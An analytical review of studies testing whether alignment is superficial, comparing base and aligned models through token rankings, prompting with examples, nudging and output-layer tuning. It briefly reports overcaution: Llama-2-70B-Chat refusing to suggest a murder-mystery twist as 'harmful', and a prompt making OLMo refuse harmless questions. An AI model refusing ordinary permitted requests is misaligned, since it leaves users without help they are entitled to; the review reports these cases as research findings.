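Li and colleagues conclude that the size of internal changes is "only weakly correlated" with causal importance, and their abstract calls the two "largely uncorrelated". They give no correlation coefficient for this claim, though they do for other questions, such as whether the choice of mask affects the edge scores. They base the claim on charts of the two quantities by layer and on normalised entropy, which measures how evenly each quantity is spread across layers. Normalised entropy is 1 if all layers have equal values and near 0 if one layer has nearly everything. For importance, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, consistently lower than for attention change.

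Comparing entropies can't show that change and importance are weakly correlated, because entropy doesn't depend on which layers have the high values. Suppose the shares of change in a four-layer model are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the shares of importance are 1%, 2%, 7% and 90%. The entropies are about 0.92 and 0.29, but the layers rank in the same order on both measures. Li and colleagues could have calculated a rank correlation across layers for each of their 24 fine-tuned models. Until someone does, it is safer to draw only their more cautious conclusion, that the layers that change most aren't necessarily the most important.

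The comparison is also uneven because attention patterns reflect only where each head attends, while the importance scores include feed-forward blocks, which were overrepresented among the top edges relative to their number. A layer whose attention changed little but whose feed-forward block changed a lot would look important but unchanged in Li and colleagues' charts.

Differences between models support their general point better. Attention in Llama-3.2-1B changed by roughly 7 to 10 on their KL scale, compared with 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B, but fine-tuning on Yelp improved Llama-2-7B's Yelp score by 91% and Llama-3.2-1B's by only 34%. These gains are relative, so they depend partly on how badly each base model did, but a small internal change can clearly come with a large change in performance.

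Li and colleagues also tested whether the important components matter when a model learns a second task. Fine-tuning on one task usually made a model worse at a different kind of task, and the drop tended to be larger when the two tasks shared more important components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning improved performance on the other task in all nine cases, by 2% to 84% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that changing these components hurts performance on the other task. But Li and colleagues didn't test freezing an equal number of other components, and training fewer weights might reduce the damage by itself.

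They acknowledge that their three kinds of task don't include demanding reasoning and that larger models may behave differently. Their models are also task-specific, so the results are only indirect evidence about assistants.

The main difficulty in relating this result to the superficial alignment hypothesis is that importance was measured only in the fine-tuned models. A component may matter for translation because pretraining had already made it useful, in which case it needed little change during fine-tuning. A defender of the hypothesis would therefore expect a weak relation between change and importance, but the same relation could appear if a model learned something new through small changes in a few important components. Scoring the same edges in the base model would help separate the two explanations.

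## Comparing next-token rankings of base and aligned models

Similarity scores and patching are used to study a model's internals, but the token claim, that alignment affects few of the tokens a model writes, can be tested using only the next-token probabilities of the base and aligned models. Lin and colleagues did this for three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. At most positions, the base model ranked first the token that the aligned model had written, and they regard this as strong, direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Later studies have found similar agreement in other models. But two models can agree on most tokens and still differ greatly in what they can do, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

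### The procedure

The method has four steps:

1. Give a question $q$ to the aligned model and let it write an answer, $o_1, \dots, o_T$, by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable token.
2. At each position $t$, give the base model the context $x_t = (q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$, which is the question plus the aligned model's answer so far. Record the probability that the base model assigns to every token in the vocabulary.
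3. Sort the tokens from most to least probable and find $o_t$ in the list. Its place is the base rank, $\eta_t$.
4. Label the position unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is above 3.

Put as a formula, the base rank is one more than the number of tokens that the base model prefers to the aligned model's choice:

$$\eta_t = 1 + \#\{v : P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x_t) > P_{\text{base}}(o_t \mid x_t)\}$$

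The base model writes no text in this procedure. It only assigns probabilities to text that already exists.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the aligned model answers "Thank you for asking! Canberra is the capital." The probabilities in the table are made up, and each word counts as one token.

| Token | Aligned probability | Base probability | Base rank | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
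| Thank | 0.85 | 0.0004 | 310 | Shifted |
| you | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1 | Unshifted |
| for | 0.99 | 0.62 | 1 | Unshifted |
| asking | 0.92 | 0.20 | 2 | Marginal |
| ! | 0.97 | 0.45 | 1 | Unshifted |
| Canberra | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1 | Unshifted |
| is | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1 | Unshifted |
| the | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1 | Unshifted |
| capital | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1 | Unshifted |
| . | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 | Unshifted |

The base model would rarely start with "Thank", but after that word it ranks "you" first. After "Thank you for", it ranks "your" above "asking", which makes that position marginal. Eight of the ten positions are unshifted, including the one that contains the fact.

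### What the rankings showed

Lin and colleagues used 800 ordinary requests and 200 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, Llama-2-Chat, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. They also compared Llama-2-7B with Vicuna, and Mistral-7B with Mistral-Instruct. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning, while Llama-2-Chat was also trained on human preferences.

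The study reports that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted across the three pairs. The 92.2% figure leaves 7.8%, slightly outside that range, and the study's project page, *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (2023), gives 5% to 8%. Even a small percentage can mean many tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers averaged 247 words on these prompts, and a word takes at least one token, so a typical answer has about 19 or more shifted tokens and at least 55 tokens that were not the base model's first choice.

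The three pairs shared many frequently shifted words, such as "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To". Others were greetings and pleasantries ("Hello", "Thank", "glad"), words of apology and refusal, words and numbers that begin a list, and the first token of "Remember", which usually introduced a final piece of advice. In an answer about dogs, the name "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length mostly appeared at unshifted positions. Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment mainly changes stylistic tokens, and that the knowledge in the answers comes from the base model.

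The differences also shrank as answers went on. The KL divergence between the two models fell, and the base model's probability for the aligned model's token rose, approaching 1 near the end. The average base rank was below 5 soon after the fifth token.

### Scoring text that the aligned model wrote

At every position after the first, the base model's context includes words that the aligned model chose. Lin and colleagues take this to show that a suitable opening is enough to bring out what the base model knows. For example, given the question followed only by "Thank you for asking! The", the base model can write a fluent answer by itself. This is good evidence for the knowledge claim, at least for facts of this kind.

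This comparison doesn't show what the base model does without the opening of the aligned model's answer. A base model that repeats the question or invents further ones goes wrong at or near the first token. The method records one shifted position there, then continues from the aligned model's token instead. A pair of models could therefore have very few shifted tokens even if the base model almost never answered a question on its own.

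The prefix can also supply the hard part of an answer. For example, an aligned model might solve an equation with a clever substitution that the base model would not have tried. Naming the substitution might take three tokens, and the routine algebra that follows might take 200. With the substitution already in the prefix, the base model could rank every token of the algebra first, even if it could not solve the equation on its own.

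Some of the agreement comes from tokens that are easy to predict from the preceding text. In an answer about the creators of Superman that Lin and colleagues show, Llama-2's tokeniser splits "Siegel" into two tokens and "1938" into four. After "Jerry Sie", most competent language models would rank "gel" first. Fixed phrases, repeated names and punctuation are also easy to predict. The 77.7% should therefore be compared with how often two models agree when one clearly lacks the other's abilities.

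In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics and science problems to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. They then checked how often its tokens matched the first choices of much smaller models, with 1.5 billion parameters. Through most of a response, Qwen2.5-1.5B and its instruction-tuned version agreed with the large model at about 70% to 80% of positions, similar to the figure for Llama-2.

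Yet the large model solved 66.7% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, and the small instruction-tuned model solved none. The comparison is imperfect, because long mathematical working may be more predictable than a chat answer. Still, it shows that a model can agree with another on three-quarters of tokens and almost completely lack its ability to solve the problems.

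The decline at later positions probably has a similar cause. A longer prefix gives the base model more evidence that it is in the middle of an assistant's answer, and it learned in pretraining to continue a text in the same style. The decline therefore shows how well context can substitute for training, but training may still have affected the later tokens, since they might have been quite different without the aligned model's opening.

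Averages at different positions also cover different sets of answers. The average at position 400 includes only answers with at least 400 tokens, which may come from different kinds of question than shorter answers do. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), which applies the ranking method to reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, warns that absolute positions can mislead when response lengths vary, and instead divides each response into 100 equal parts.

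The two models also receive different prompts. Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2-Chat its official chat format and a system prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless. They gave the base model headings marking a query and an answer, but no system prompt. The measured shift therefore combines the effects of training and the system prompt. With the same system prompt, the base model might have ranked "cannot" or "However" higher, in which case the study overstates how much training changed the rankings. On the other hand, the headings already indicate to the base model that an answer should follow, which a bare question would not.

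### Large changes that leave the rank the same

A rank shows the order of the tokens but not the distances between them. In the Canberra example, the base model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.30 and the aligned model gives it 0.99. The position counts as unshifted because no other token has a higher base probability. To find the smallest KL divergence consistent with these two numbers, treat all the other tokens as one:

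$$0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.30} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.70} \approx 1.14 \text{ nats}$$

Splitting the remaining probability among separate tokens can only raise this figure. Sampling from the base model at this point would give a word other than "Canberra" 70% of the time, perhaps "Sydney", while the aligned model almost always gives the correct answer. Rank is the right measure for greedy decoding, because both models would write "Canberra". But people often run chat models with random sampling, and then the probabilities matter.

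A real case occurs in the answer about Superman, after the words "two American comic book". Llama-2-7B gave "writers" 58.2%, "cre" (the start of "creators") 16.4% and "artists" 13.2%, while the chat model gave "artists" 48.4% and "writers" 45.4%. The position counts as marginal because "artists" has a base rank of 3, even though the chat model gave the two words nearly equal probability and went on to write "artists and writers". The published probabilities imply a KL divergence of at least 0.43 nats, less than half the minimum for "Canberra", which counts as unshifted.

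The cut-off at rank 3 is also an imperfect guide to a token's probability. If a base model gives its first choice a probability of 0.98 and its third choice 0.005, the third choice counts as marginal even though sampling would produce it only about once in 200 tries. If five tokens have probabilities between 0.19 and 0.21, the fourth counts as shifted even though sampling would produce it almost one time in five.

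How often does this matter in practice? The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba measured both ranks and probabilities in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). It compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, scoring text that the trained versions had written. Instead of the KL divergence, it used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

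$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

This measure is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. The study treats values above 0.1 as high divergence, so the "Canberra" position, which would score at least 0.32, would count as high.

At the high-divergence positions, about 30% of the trained model's first choices were already the base model's first choice, and from 80% to over 90% were in the base model's top three, depending on the training recipe. The ranking method would therefore label nearly a third of the most strongly changed positions as unshifted, and only a small minority as shifted. These results come from reasoning models, and nobody seems to have published the same breakdown for Llama-2 and its chat version, but they show that the problem occurs in practice.

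*Sparse but Critical* concludes that reinforcement learning mostly moves probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model, which seems to support the superficial alignment hypothesis. This is a fair description of the ranks, but whether the change is superficial depends on the combined effect of hundreds of successive token choices.

### Small differences over a long answer

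The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In the Canberra example, this product is about 0.62 for the aligned model, which would therefore write exactly this answer in about 62% of samples. For the base model, the product is about 0.000004, which means about one sample in 250,000. Most of the gap comes from "Thank". Eight of the nine remaining positions are unshifted, but even with "Thank" already in place, the base model would complete the answer in the same words only 1% of the time.

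The effect grows quickly with length. If a base model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, it ranks all of them first, and no position is even marginal. But the probability of the whole answer is

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$$

If the aligned model gives each token a probability of 0.99, it writes the same answer with probability 0.37, about 14,000 times the base model's probability.

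An average probability can hide a few very unlikely tokens. Nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.09 average 0.90, but the product of their probabilities is 0.08, compared with 0.35 for ten tokens at 0.90 each. Lin and colleagues report that the base model's average probability approaches 1 late in an answer, but a few very unlikely tokens could still make the whole answer improbable.

The KL divergence handles length better, because the divergences at individual positions add up to the divergence for the whole answer:

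$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{align}}(o \mid q) \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}(o \mid q)\big) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{align}}(\cdot \mid x_t) \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x_t)\big)\right]$$

This average is over answers sampled from the aligned model, so greedy answers only approximate it. Even a difference of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 25 nats over 250 tokens. The aligned model would then be roughly $e^{25}$, or 70 billion, times as likely as the base model to produce a typical answer.

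These numbers refute the idea that the two models behave almost identically, but they are much weaker evidence about what the models know. There are many ways to state that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a base model could give each one a tiny probability while usually getting the fact right. To test the claim about knowledge, researchers would need to estimate the total probability of all correct answers by sampling many answers from the base model and grading them.

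For long reasoning problems, however, even small differences at each step can decide whether the model succeeds. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly 80% of the time. If any wrong decision ruins the solution, the model succeeds in about 1% of attempts. Raising the accuracy of each decision to 98% increases the success rate to 67%. All 20 positions would still count as unshifted, because the base model already ranked the correct choice first.

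### Words that mark a decision

Lin and colleagues count safety disclaimers among the stylistic tokens, and their list of frequently shifted words includes "cannot", "sorry" and "Instead". But when someone asks for help with a crime, "cannot" determines whether instructions follow. "However" often affects the content of an answer too. If a user asks whether two medicines are safe together and the answer says they usually are, "However" introduces a qualification to that advice. Both words may be among the base model's candidates in such contexts, but choosing them changes what the user learns.

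Their own case studies show how much can depend on such a choice. When a user asked for a good twist for a murder mystery, Llama-2-70B-Chat replied that it "cannot suggest or promote" harmful activities such as murder mysteries. It offered ideas for a scavenger hunt and a writing workshop instead of a twist. The rest of the refusal may have been easy for the base model to predict after "cannot", so a token count could make alignment's effect on this answer look small.

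Refusal doesn't fit well into either of the debate's original categories, knowledge and format. It isn't knowledge, because the probing results suggest that a base model may well encode whether a request is harmful. It also isn't just a format, like a numbered list, because it determines whether the user gets an answer. Describing alignment as a change of style leaves out most of the difference in safety between the base and aligned models. On the 200 harmful prompts, ChatGPT as a judge gave Llama-2-7B-Chat an average safety score of 5.00 out of 5, while the base model with a simple template got 1.57.

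A single word can also reverse a factual answer. When asked whether the company Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7B-Instruct said it had not. Its base model, given a few example answers in the prompt, correctly named Meta. Fine-tuning seems to have made a known fact harder to retrieve, and the error starts with "No" in place of "Yes". Under the usual labels, that change counts as at most one shifted position near the start of the answer.

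The list of shifted words is also weak evidence because it shows which words are shifted most often, and the study doesn't report what share of all shifted tokens are stylistic. Greetings and connectives appear in answers on every subject, while a name or a technical term may appear in only one. If 300 of 1,000 shifted tokens were "However", "Here" or "Thank", and the other 700 were different content words that occurred once each, the list would contain almost only stylistic words, even though most of the shifted tokens were content words.

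*Sparse but Critical* found that "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but that the two models hardly differed at most of its occurrences. It concluded that the word alone doesn't determine whether a position has changed, and that its role in the reasoning probably matters more. A better test would have people read a random sample of shifted positions in context and judge whether the base model's preferred word would have changed the meaning.

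### Later comparisons

Later studies have used the ranking method on newer models, but each changes an important part of the original design. The results numerically closest to the original's come from *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which compares two ways of teaching a model to reason. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 114,000 worked solutions, half of them general mathematics and half derived from programming problems. Its reinforcement learning used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average.

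After supervised fine-tuning, 78.9% of positions were unshifted, 15.6% marginal and 5.5% shifted, very close to the results for Llama-2. After GRPO, only 0.2% were shifted. However, the starting models were already instruction-tuned, so these figures measure only the effect of further training and exclude any earlier shift from the base models.

The study also shows that the number of shifted positions is a poor measure of how much a model has improved. On held-out problems like those used in training, Qwen3-8B, one of the three models tested, improved from 41.2% to 44.5% with supervised fine-tuning and to 52.2% with GRPO. GRPO thus brought more than three times the improvement while shifting far fewer tokens. Qwen3-8B's responses averaged about 1,330 tokens by the end of GRPO training, so a shifted share of 0.2% would mean about three shifted tokens in a typical response.

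Zhang and colleagues also see a difference in which words shifted. After supervised fine-tuning, these were often words from task descriptions, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid". After GRPO, they included "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined", which the team takes as a sign of targeted changes to reasoning. The evidence for this is thin, because words like "sum" are common in any mathematical text, and the lists have the same weakness as the one for Llama-2. But the GRPO list clearly doesn't resemble the greetings and disclaimers that dominated the earlier study.

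*ADEPT* (2025) applies the method to continual pretraining, which trains a model on more text about a chosen subject to add knowledge. In mathematics, this training shifted only 1.24% of token positions, which suggests that a low share of shifted tokens does not show that a model has learned only style.

| Comparison | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
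| Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO on reasoning (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Continual pretraining on mathematics (*ADEPT*) | 91.5% | 7.3% | 1.2% |

By this measure, training meant to add mathematical knowledge looks more superficial than training a chat model. The questions came from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and many may have had little to do with what the model had newly learned. That could reasonably explain the low figure, but the same explanation could apply to alignment, because a model can learn something important that affects few of the tokens in a general test.

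*Sparse but Critical* is the only one of these later studies to compare a large base model with versions trained directly from it by reinforcement learning. The base and trained models had nearly the same probabilities at more than 98% of positions with a recipe called SimpleRL, and at more than 83% with another called DAPO. DAPO has no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point, so such a penalty can't fully explain the similarity. A likelier reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers and mostly strengthens choices it was already making. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate text from elsewhere, changed the probabilities at far more positions.

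DAPO nevertheless raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 8% to about 45%. The improvement depends on the changed tokens, since replacing about 8% of the base model's tokens with DAPO's choices recovers it, and replacing about 10% of DAPO's tokens with the base model's choices erases it. The PRISM study similarly found large gains from reinforcement learning while CKA stayed near 1.

*Sparse but Critical* only partly reproduced the decline with position. Divergence was highest at the start of a response and lower in the middle, but it rose slightly near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses varied widely, with large differences scattered throughout.

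Li, Yang and colleagues found that the decline reversed in the reasoning model they studied. Its disagreement with the two small models that had no reasoning training fell to about 20%, then rose to around 30%. Disagreement between the small instruction-tuned model and its own base model fell and stayed low, as in the earlier study. Size alone can't explain the reversal, because another model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on reasoning data similar to the large model's, disagreed with the large model less from the beginning and showed no rebound.

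Most of the disagreement came at the start of sentences. The rate dropped from about 40% to about 15% over the first few tokens of a sentence and kept falling until the next sentence began. The words involved were typically "wait", "perhaps", "maybe", "let" and "alternatively". The reasoning model can reconsider or change direction at each new sentence, so a long prefix doesn't reduce the other models' disagreement with it the way it does in an ordinary chat answer.

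Li, Yang and colleagues describe these words as stylistic, but they also conclude that reasoning ability is less superficial than instruction-following. These claims are hard to reconcile if "stylistic" means that the words don't affect the substance. "Wait" could be a verbal habit that changes nothing, or it could begin a check that catches an earlier error. The ranking method labels both cases the same way, and distinguishing them would require changing the word and letting the model continue.

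## Recovering aligned behaviour from a base model with small interventions

Researchers can test whether a few changed tokens matter by intervening on the base model's answer. They give the model a small amount of help, such as changing those tokens, let it write the rest itself, and grade the result. Counting shifted tokens can't show whether they matter, because at every position the base model is continuing text that the aligned model wrote.

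Such tests bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis because a small intervention can add only limited information to a model. If a prompt that never mentions chemistry gets a base model to answer chemistry questions as well as its aligned version does, the base model must have learned the chemistry in pretraining. This argument fails if the prompt contains part of the answer, so an intervention's content matters as much as its size. A failed test is less informative than a successful one, because a better prompt might have worked.

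### A prompt with three examples

Lin and colleagues followed their token counts with URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), a prompting method that puts the same 1,011 tokens before every question. These tokens consist of a system prompt, adapted from Llama-2-Chat's, with instructions to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, and three questions with sample answers. The questions are about types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers are friendly and use numbered points where useful. The torture question gets a refusal and a suggestion to talk to someone or go to the authorities.

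They tested URIAL on the 1,000 prompts from their token study. GPT-4 scored answers to the 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the safety of answers to the other 200. When people compared pairs of answers, they agreed with the GPT judgements 87.8% of the time.

Llama-2-7B scored 2.90 on average with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, close to Llama-2-Chat's 4.47. With stronger base models, URIAL beat the official aligned versions, scoring 4.63 against 4.44 for Mistral-7B and 4.74 against 4.67 for Llama-2-70B. With plainly written examples and no system prompt, Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18, so the styling of the prompt accounts for most of the gain.

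The scoring favours URIAL because clarity and engagement depend partly on style, which its examples demonstrate. Lin and colleagues also report that open models, including those using URIAL, were weak at coding and mathematics, and say these tasks may still need fine-tuning.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) later found a clearer gap in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*. They ran URIAL on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores the answers to a question and then a follow-up, each out of 10. The table shows five of their nine comparisons.

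| Base model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: aligned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the aligned version on first answers only for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both from the original study. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the aligned model's first-answer score rose by 1.59 points and URIAL's by 0.10, so the prompt drew almost none of the newer aligned model's improvement out of the base model.

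Some of the gap on follow-ups arises because the prompt's examples all stop after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, and three more two-turn examples brought it to 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the aligned version. Adding single-turn examples stopped helping after about 10 to 30. A search for the best examples raised the model's first-answer score to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the aligned version, but the search selected examples by the MT-Bench scores they produced, so that result is probably optimistic.

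Zhao and colleagues also found that URIAL contributed less than it first seemed to. The original study always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the base model needed even less help to give good answers. With more random sampling, however, its answers got much worse while the aligned model's stayed good, so fine-tuning made good answers more reliable.

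Style explains much of the examples' effect, but not all of it. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 with no examples, 6.95 with URIAL's examples and 6.83 with only their answers, so the questions added little. But when each question came with an answer to a different question of the same type, the score fell back to 6.26. With answers to questions of another type, it fell to 3.73. The base model apparently also learns from the examples how an answer should relate to its question.

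The fairest comparison uses the same examples as a prompt and as training data. With high-quality examples, prompting and fine-tuning scored almost the same on first answers, but fine-tuning did clearly better on follow-ups.

### Borrowing words from a smaller aligned model

A fixed prompt can't react to what the base model writes. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, instead let a small aligned model step in during the answer. The large base model writes for as long as it is confident. When the probability of its first choice falls below a threshold $\gamma$, the small model supplies the next word, and the base model carries on from there:

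$$\text{next word from} \begin{cases} \text{the base model} & \text{if } \max_v P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x_t) \ge \gamma \\ \text{the small aligned model} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, Llama-2-70B was asked how many of 43 pupils missed selection for a basketball team if 26 got called back. It immediately gave the wrong answer, 21. With nudging, the small model began "Sure, I'd" and the base model continued the sentence. The small model later inserted "So, let's", which led to step-by-step working and the correct answer, 17.

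The rule relies on base models being uncertain where alignment changes their behaviour. For Llama-2-70B on mathematics problems, only 11% of all positions fell below a threshold of 0.5, but these included over 80% of the positions with a base rank above 3. The rule changes nothing at positions where the base model is confident, even if the aligned model would disagree.

Fei and colleagues tested three model families on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, without giving the models any examples. The table shows average scores in per cent.

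| Family | Large base model | Small aligned model | Base model with nudging | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In most cases, the small aligned model supplied only about 10% of the tokens, many of which were formatting or linking words. Using a larger base model helped substantially, but nudging it with a larger aligned model brought little extra benefit.

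The base models' low scores make the improvement from nudging look bigger than it is. On a task about whether a coin ends up heads or tails, Gemma-2-27B scored 7.6%, although guessing would get about half right. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, so nudging helped partly by getting it to answer at all. The superficial alignment hypothesis attributes this kind of change to alignment.

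When the small model is good at the task, it is harder to tell which model solved the problem. Gemma-2's 2B aligned model scored 63.8% on the GSM8K mathematics test by itself, and the nudged 27B base model scored 74.6%. Because the small model intervenes exactly where the base model is uncertain, it may sometimes have made the difficult decisions.

One pairing of models from different families largely avoids this problem. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 25.5% on GSM8K and Gemma-2-27B scored 6.7%, but together they scored 65.3%. Llama-2-7B-Chat can hardly have supplied mathematical ability it lacked, so most of the pair's ability probably came from Gemma's pretraining. This is some of the best evidence for the knowledge claim, although Gemma's own aligned version scored 85.4%, about 20 points higher than the pair.

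Nudging beat URIAL on the benchmarks by 57.9 to 47.6 for Llama-2 and by 40.8 to 16.2 for OLMo, but URIAL's answers to open-ended requests scored slightly higher for Llama-2 and Gemma-2. The URIAL prompt made OLMo refuse harmless questions, so OLMo's low score with URIAL reflects the prompt more than what the model knows.

### Matching whole answers

A prompted base model can score well with answers quite unlike the aligned model's. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) therefore asked whether a prompted base model can produce much the same answers as the aligned one. They compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, and Mistral-7B with its aligned version, on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones from the LIMA data.

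Their measure is the overlap between the sets of words in two answers, after removing common words such as "the" and reducing the rest to their stems:

$$J(y, y') = \frac{|y \cap y'|}{|y \cup y'|}$$

For each question, they sampled five answers from the prompted base model and kept the highest overlap with an answer from the aligned model. The target was the average overlap between pairs of the aligned model's own answers to the same question. They count the behaviour as recovered if the best base answer is as close to the aligned answer as another aligned answer would be.

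The strongest prompts gave a summary of the answer as a hint, both for each example and for the new question. GPT-4 wrote the new question's summary from the aligned model's own answer. With these hints, Llama-2-7B reached an overlap of 0.33 on the open-ended questions (target 0.34) and 0.31 on the contested questions (target 0.36). Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment captures useful behaviour of the base model without extending it.

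That conclusion is too strong, because a summary tells the base model what the aligned answer contains. The result shows that the base model can expand a summary in the aligned model's style, but not that it would produce the same points without one. Without such a summary, the best prompts reached 0.27 on the contested questions, well above the 0.11 for a bare prompt but well below 0.36.

The criterion also favours the base model, because it compares the best of five base answers with an average pair of aligned ones. Even with hints, the base model's average overlap on the contested questions was 0.25. And the scale makes it hard to tell models apart. On the open-ended questions, the best of five answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a separately trained assistant, had an overlap of 0.29 with Llama-2-Chat's, not far below the target of 0.34.

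The quality scores are better evidence, because they don't depend on the hints. GPT-4 rated the base model's helpfulness on the contested questions at 2.21 out of 5 with a bare prompt, 4.38 with summaries, and 4.41 when the prompt contained Llama-2-Chat's answers to the most similar questions. Llama-2-Chat scored 4.78. So most of the improvement in helpfulness was possible without information about the target answer.

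Lake and colleagues also looked for useful content that alignment had removed. Aligned answers to the same question resembled one another more than base answers did, but each was longer and more often gave both sides. Content found only in the base answers tended to be unhelpful. For questions like these, alignment seems mostly to filter and combine what the base model would say over several attempts. The study did not include coding tasks or models above 7 billion parameters.

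### Changing only the output layer

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* describes an intervention on the model's weights instead of its text. It defines superficial knowledge as what a model can acquire through simple restyling of tokens, without changing how its layers process the relations between them. In practice, the team counts whatever a linear change at the output can capture. They keep all the base model's layers fixed and add a learned matrix $\Delta W$ to the unembedding matrix, so that the scores for the next token become

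$$\text{logits} = (W_U + \Delta W)\, h$$

where $h$ is the base model's final vector. They then run the modified base model and the aligned model on the same text and adjust $\Delta W$ to bring their probabilities together:

$$\min_{\Delta W} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{align}}(\cdot \mid x_t) \,\|\, P_{\text{base}+\Delta W}(\cdot \mid x_t)\big)$$

Distillation, which trains $\Delta W$ on the aligned model's probabilities, is meant to ensure that $\Delta W$ picks up only what alignment taught. Each cell in the table gives scores out of 100 for the base model, the base model with $\Delta W$, and the aligned model, in that order. The percentage in brackets is the share of alignment's gain that $\Delta W$ recovered.

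| Model | Mathematics (GSM8K), higher is better | Toxicity (ToxiGen), lower is better | Harmful answers (AdvBench), lower is better | True and informative answers (TruthfulQA), higher is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7, 14.0, 23.0 (53%) | 77, 0, 0 (100%) | 66, 0, 0 (100%) | 34, 66, 68 (94%) |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6, 22.6, 32.4 (62%) | 85, 0, 0 (100%) | 80, 0, 0 (100%) | 23, 55, 71 (67%) |
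| Mistral-7B | 22.4, 27.7, 44.0 (25%) | 86, 0, 0 (100%) | 92, 12, 6 (93%) | 33, 64, 75 (74%) |
| Qwen-3B | 63.8, 67.0, 72.3 (38%) | 81, 0, 0 (100%) | 29, 0, 0 (100%) | 40, 65, 74 (74%) |

The output layer recovers nearly all of the safety gain, most of the truthfulness gain and between a quarter and two-thirds of the mathematics gain. TruthfulQA and AdvBench had only 100 test questions each, so a difference of a few points on either means little.

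The safety result fits the earlier probing evidence. If the base model's final vector already encodes whether a request is harmful, a linear layer can connect that information to refusal words. But the harm and toxicity scores don't penalise needless refusals, so they don't measure how well the modified model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar.

In mathematics, Llama-2 with $\Delta W$ could set out a solution properly and still get the answer wrong. In a problem about the cost of pastries, it got all three products right but added 204, 160 and 330 to make 894. The aligned model got the correct total, 694. In another problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The modified model ignored "three times a week" and gave 180 metres instead of 540. The team concludes that alignment also improves reasoning and the use of context, which a change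 at the output can't do.

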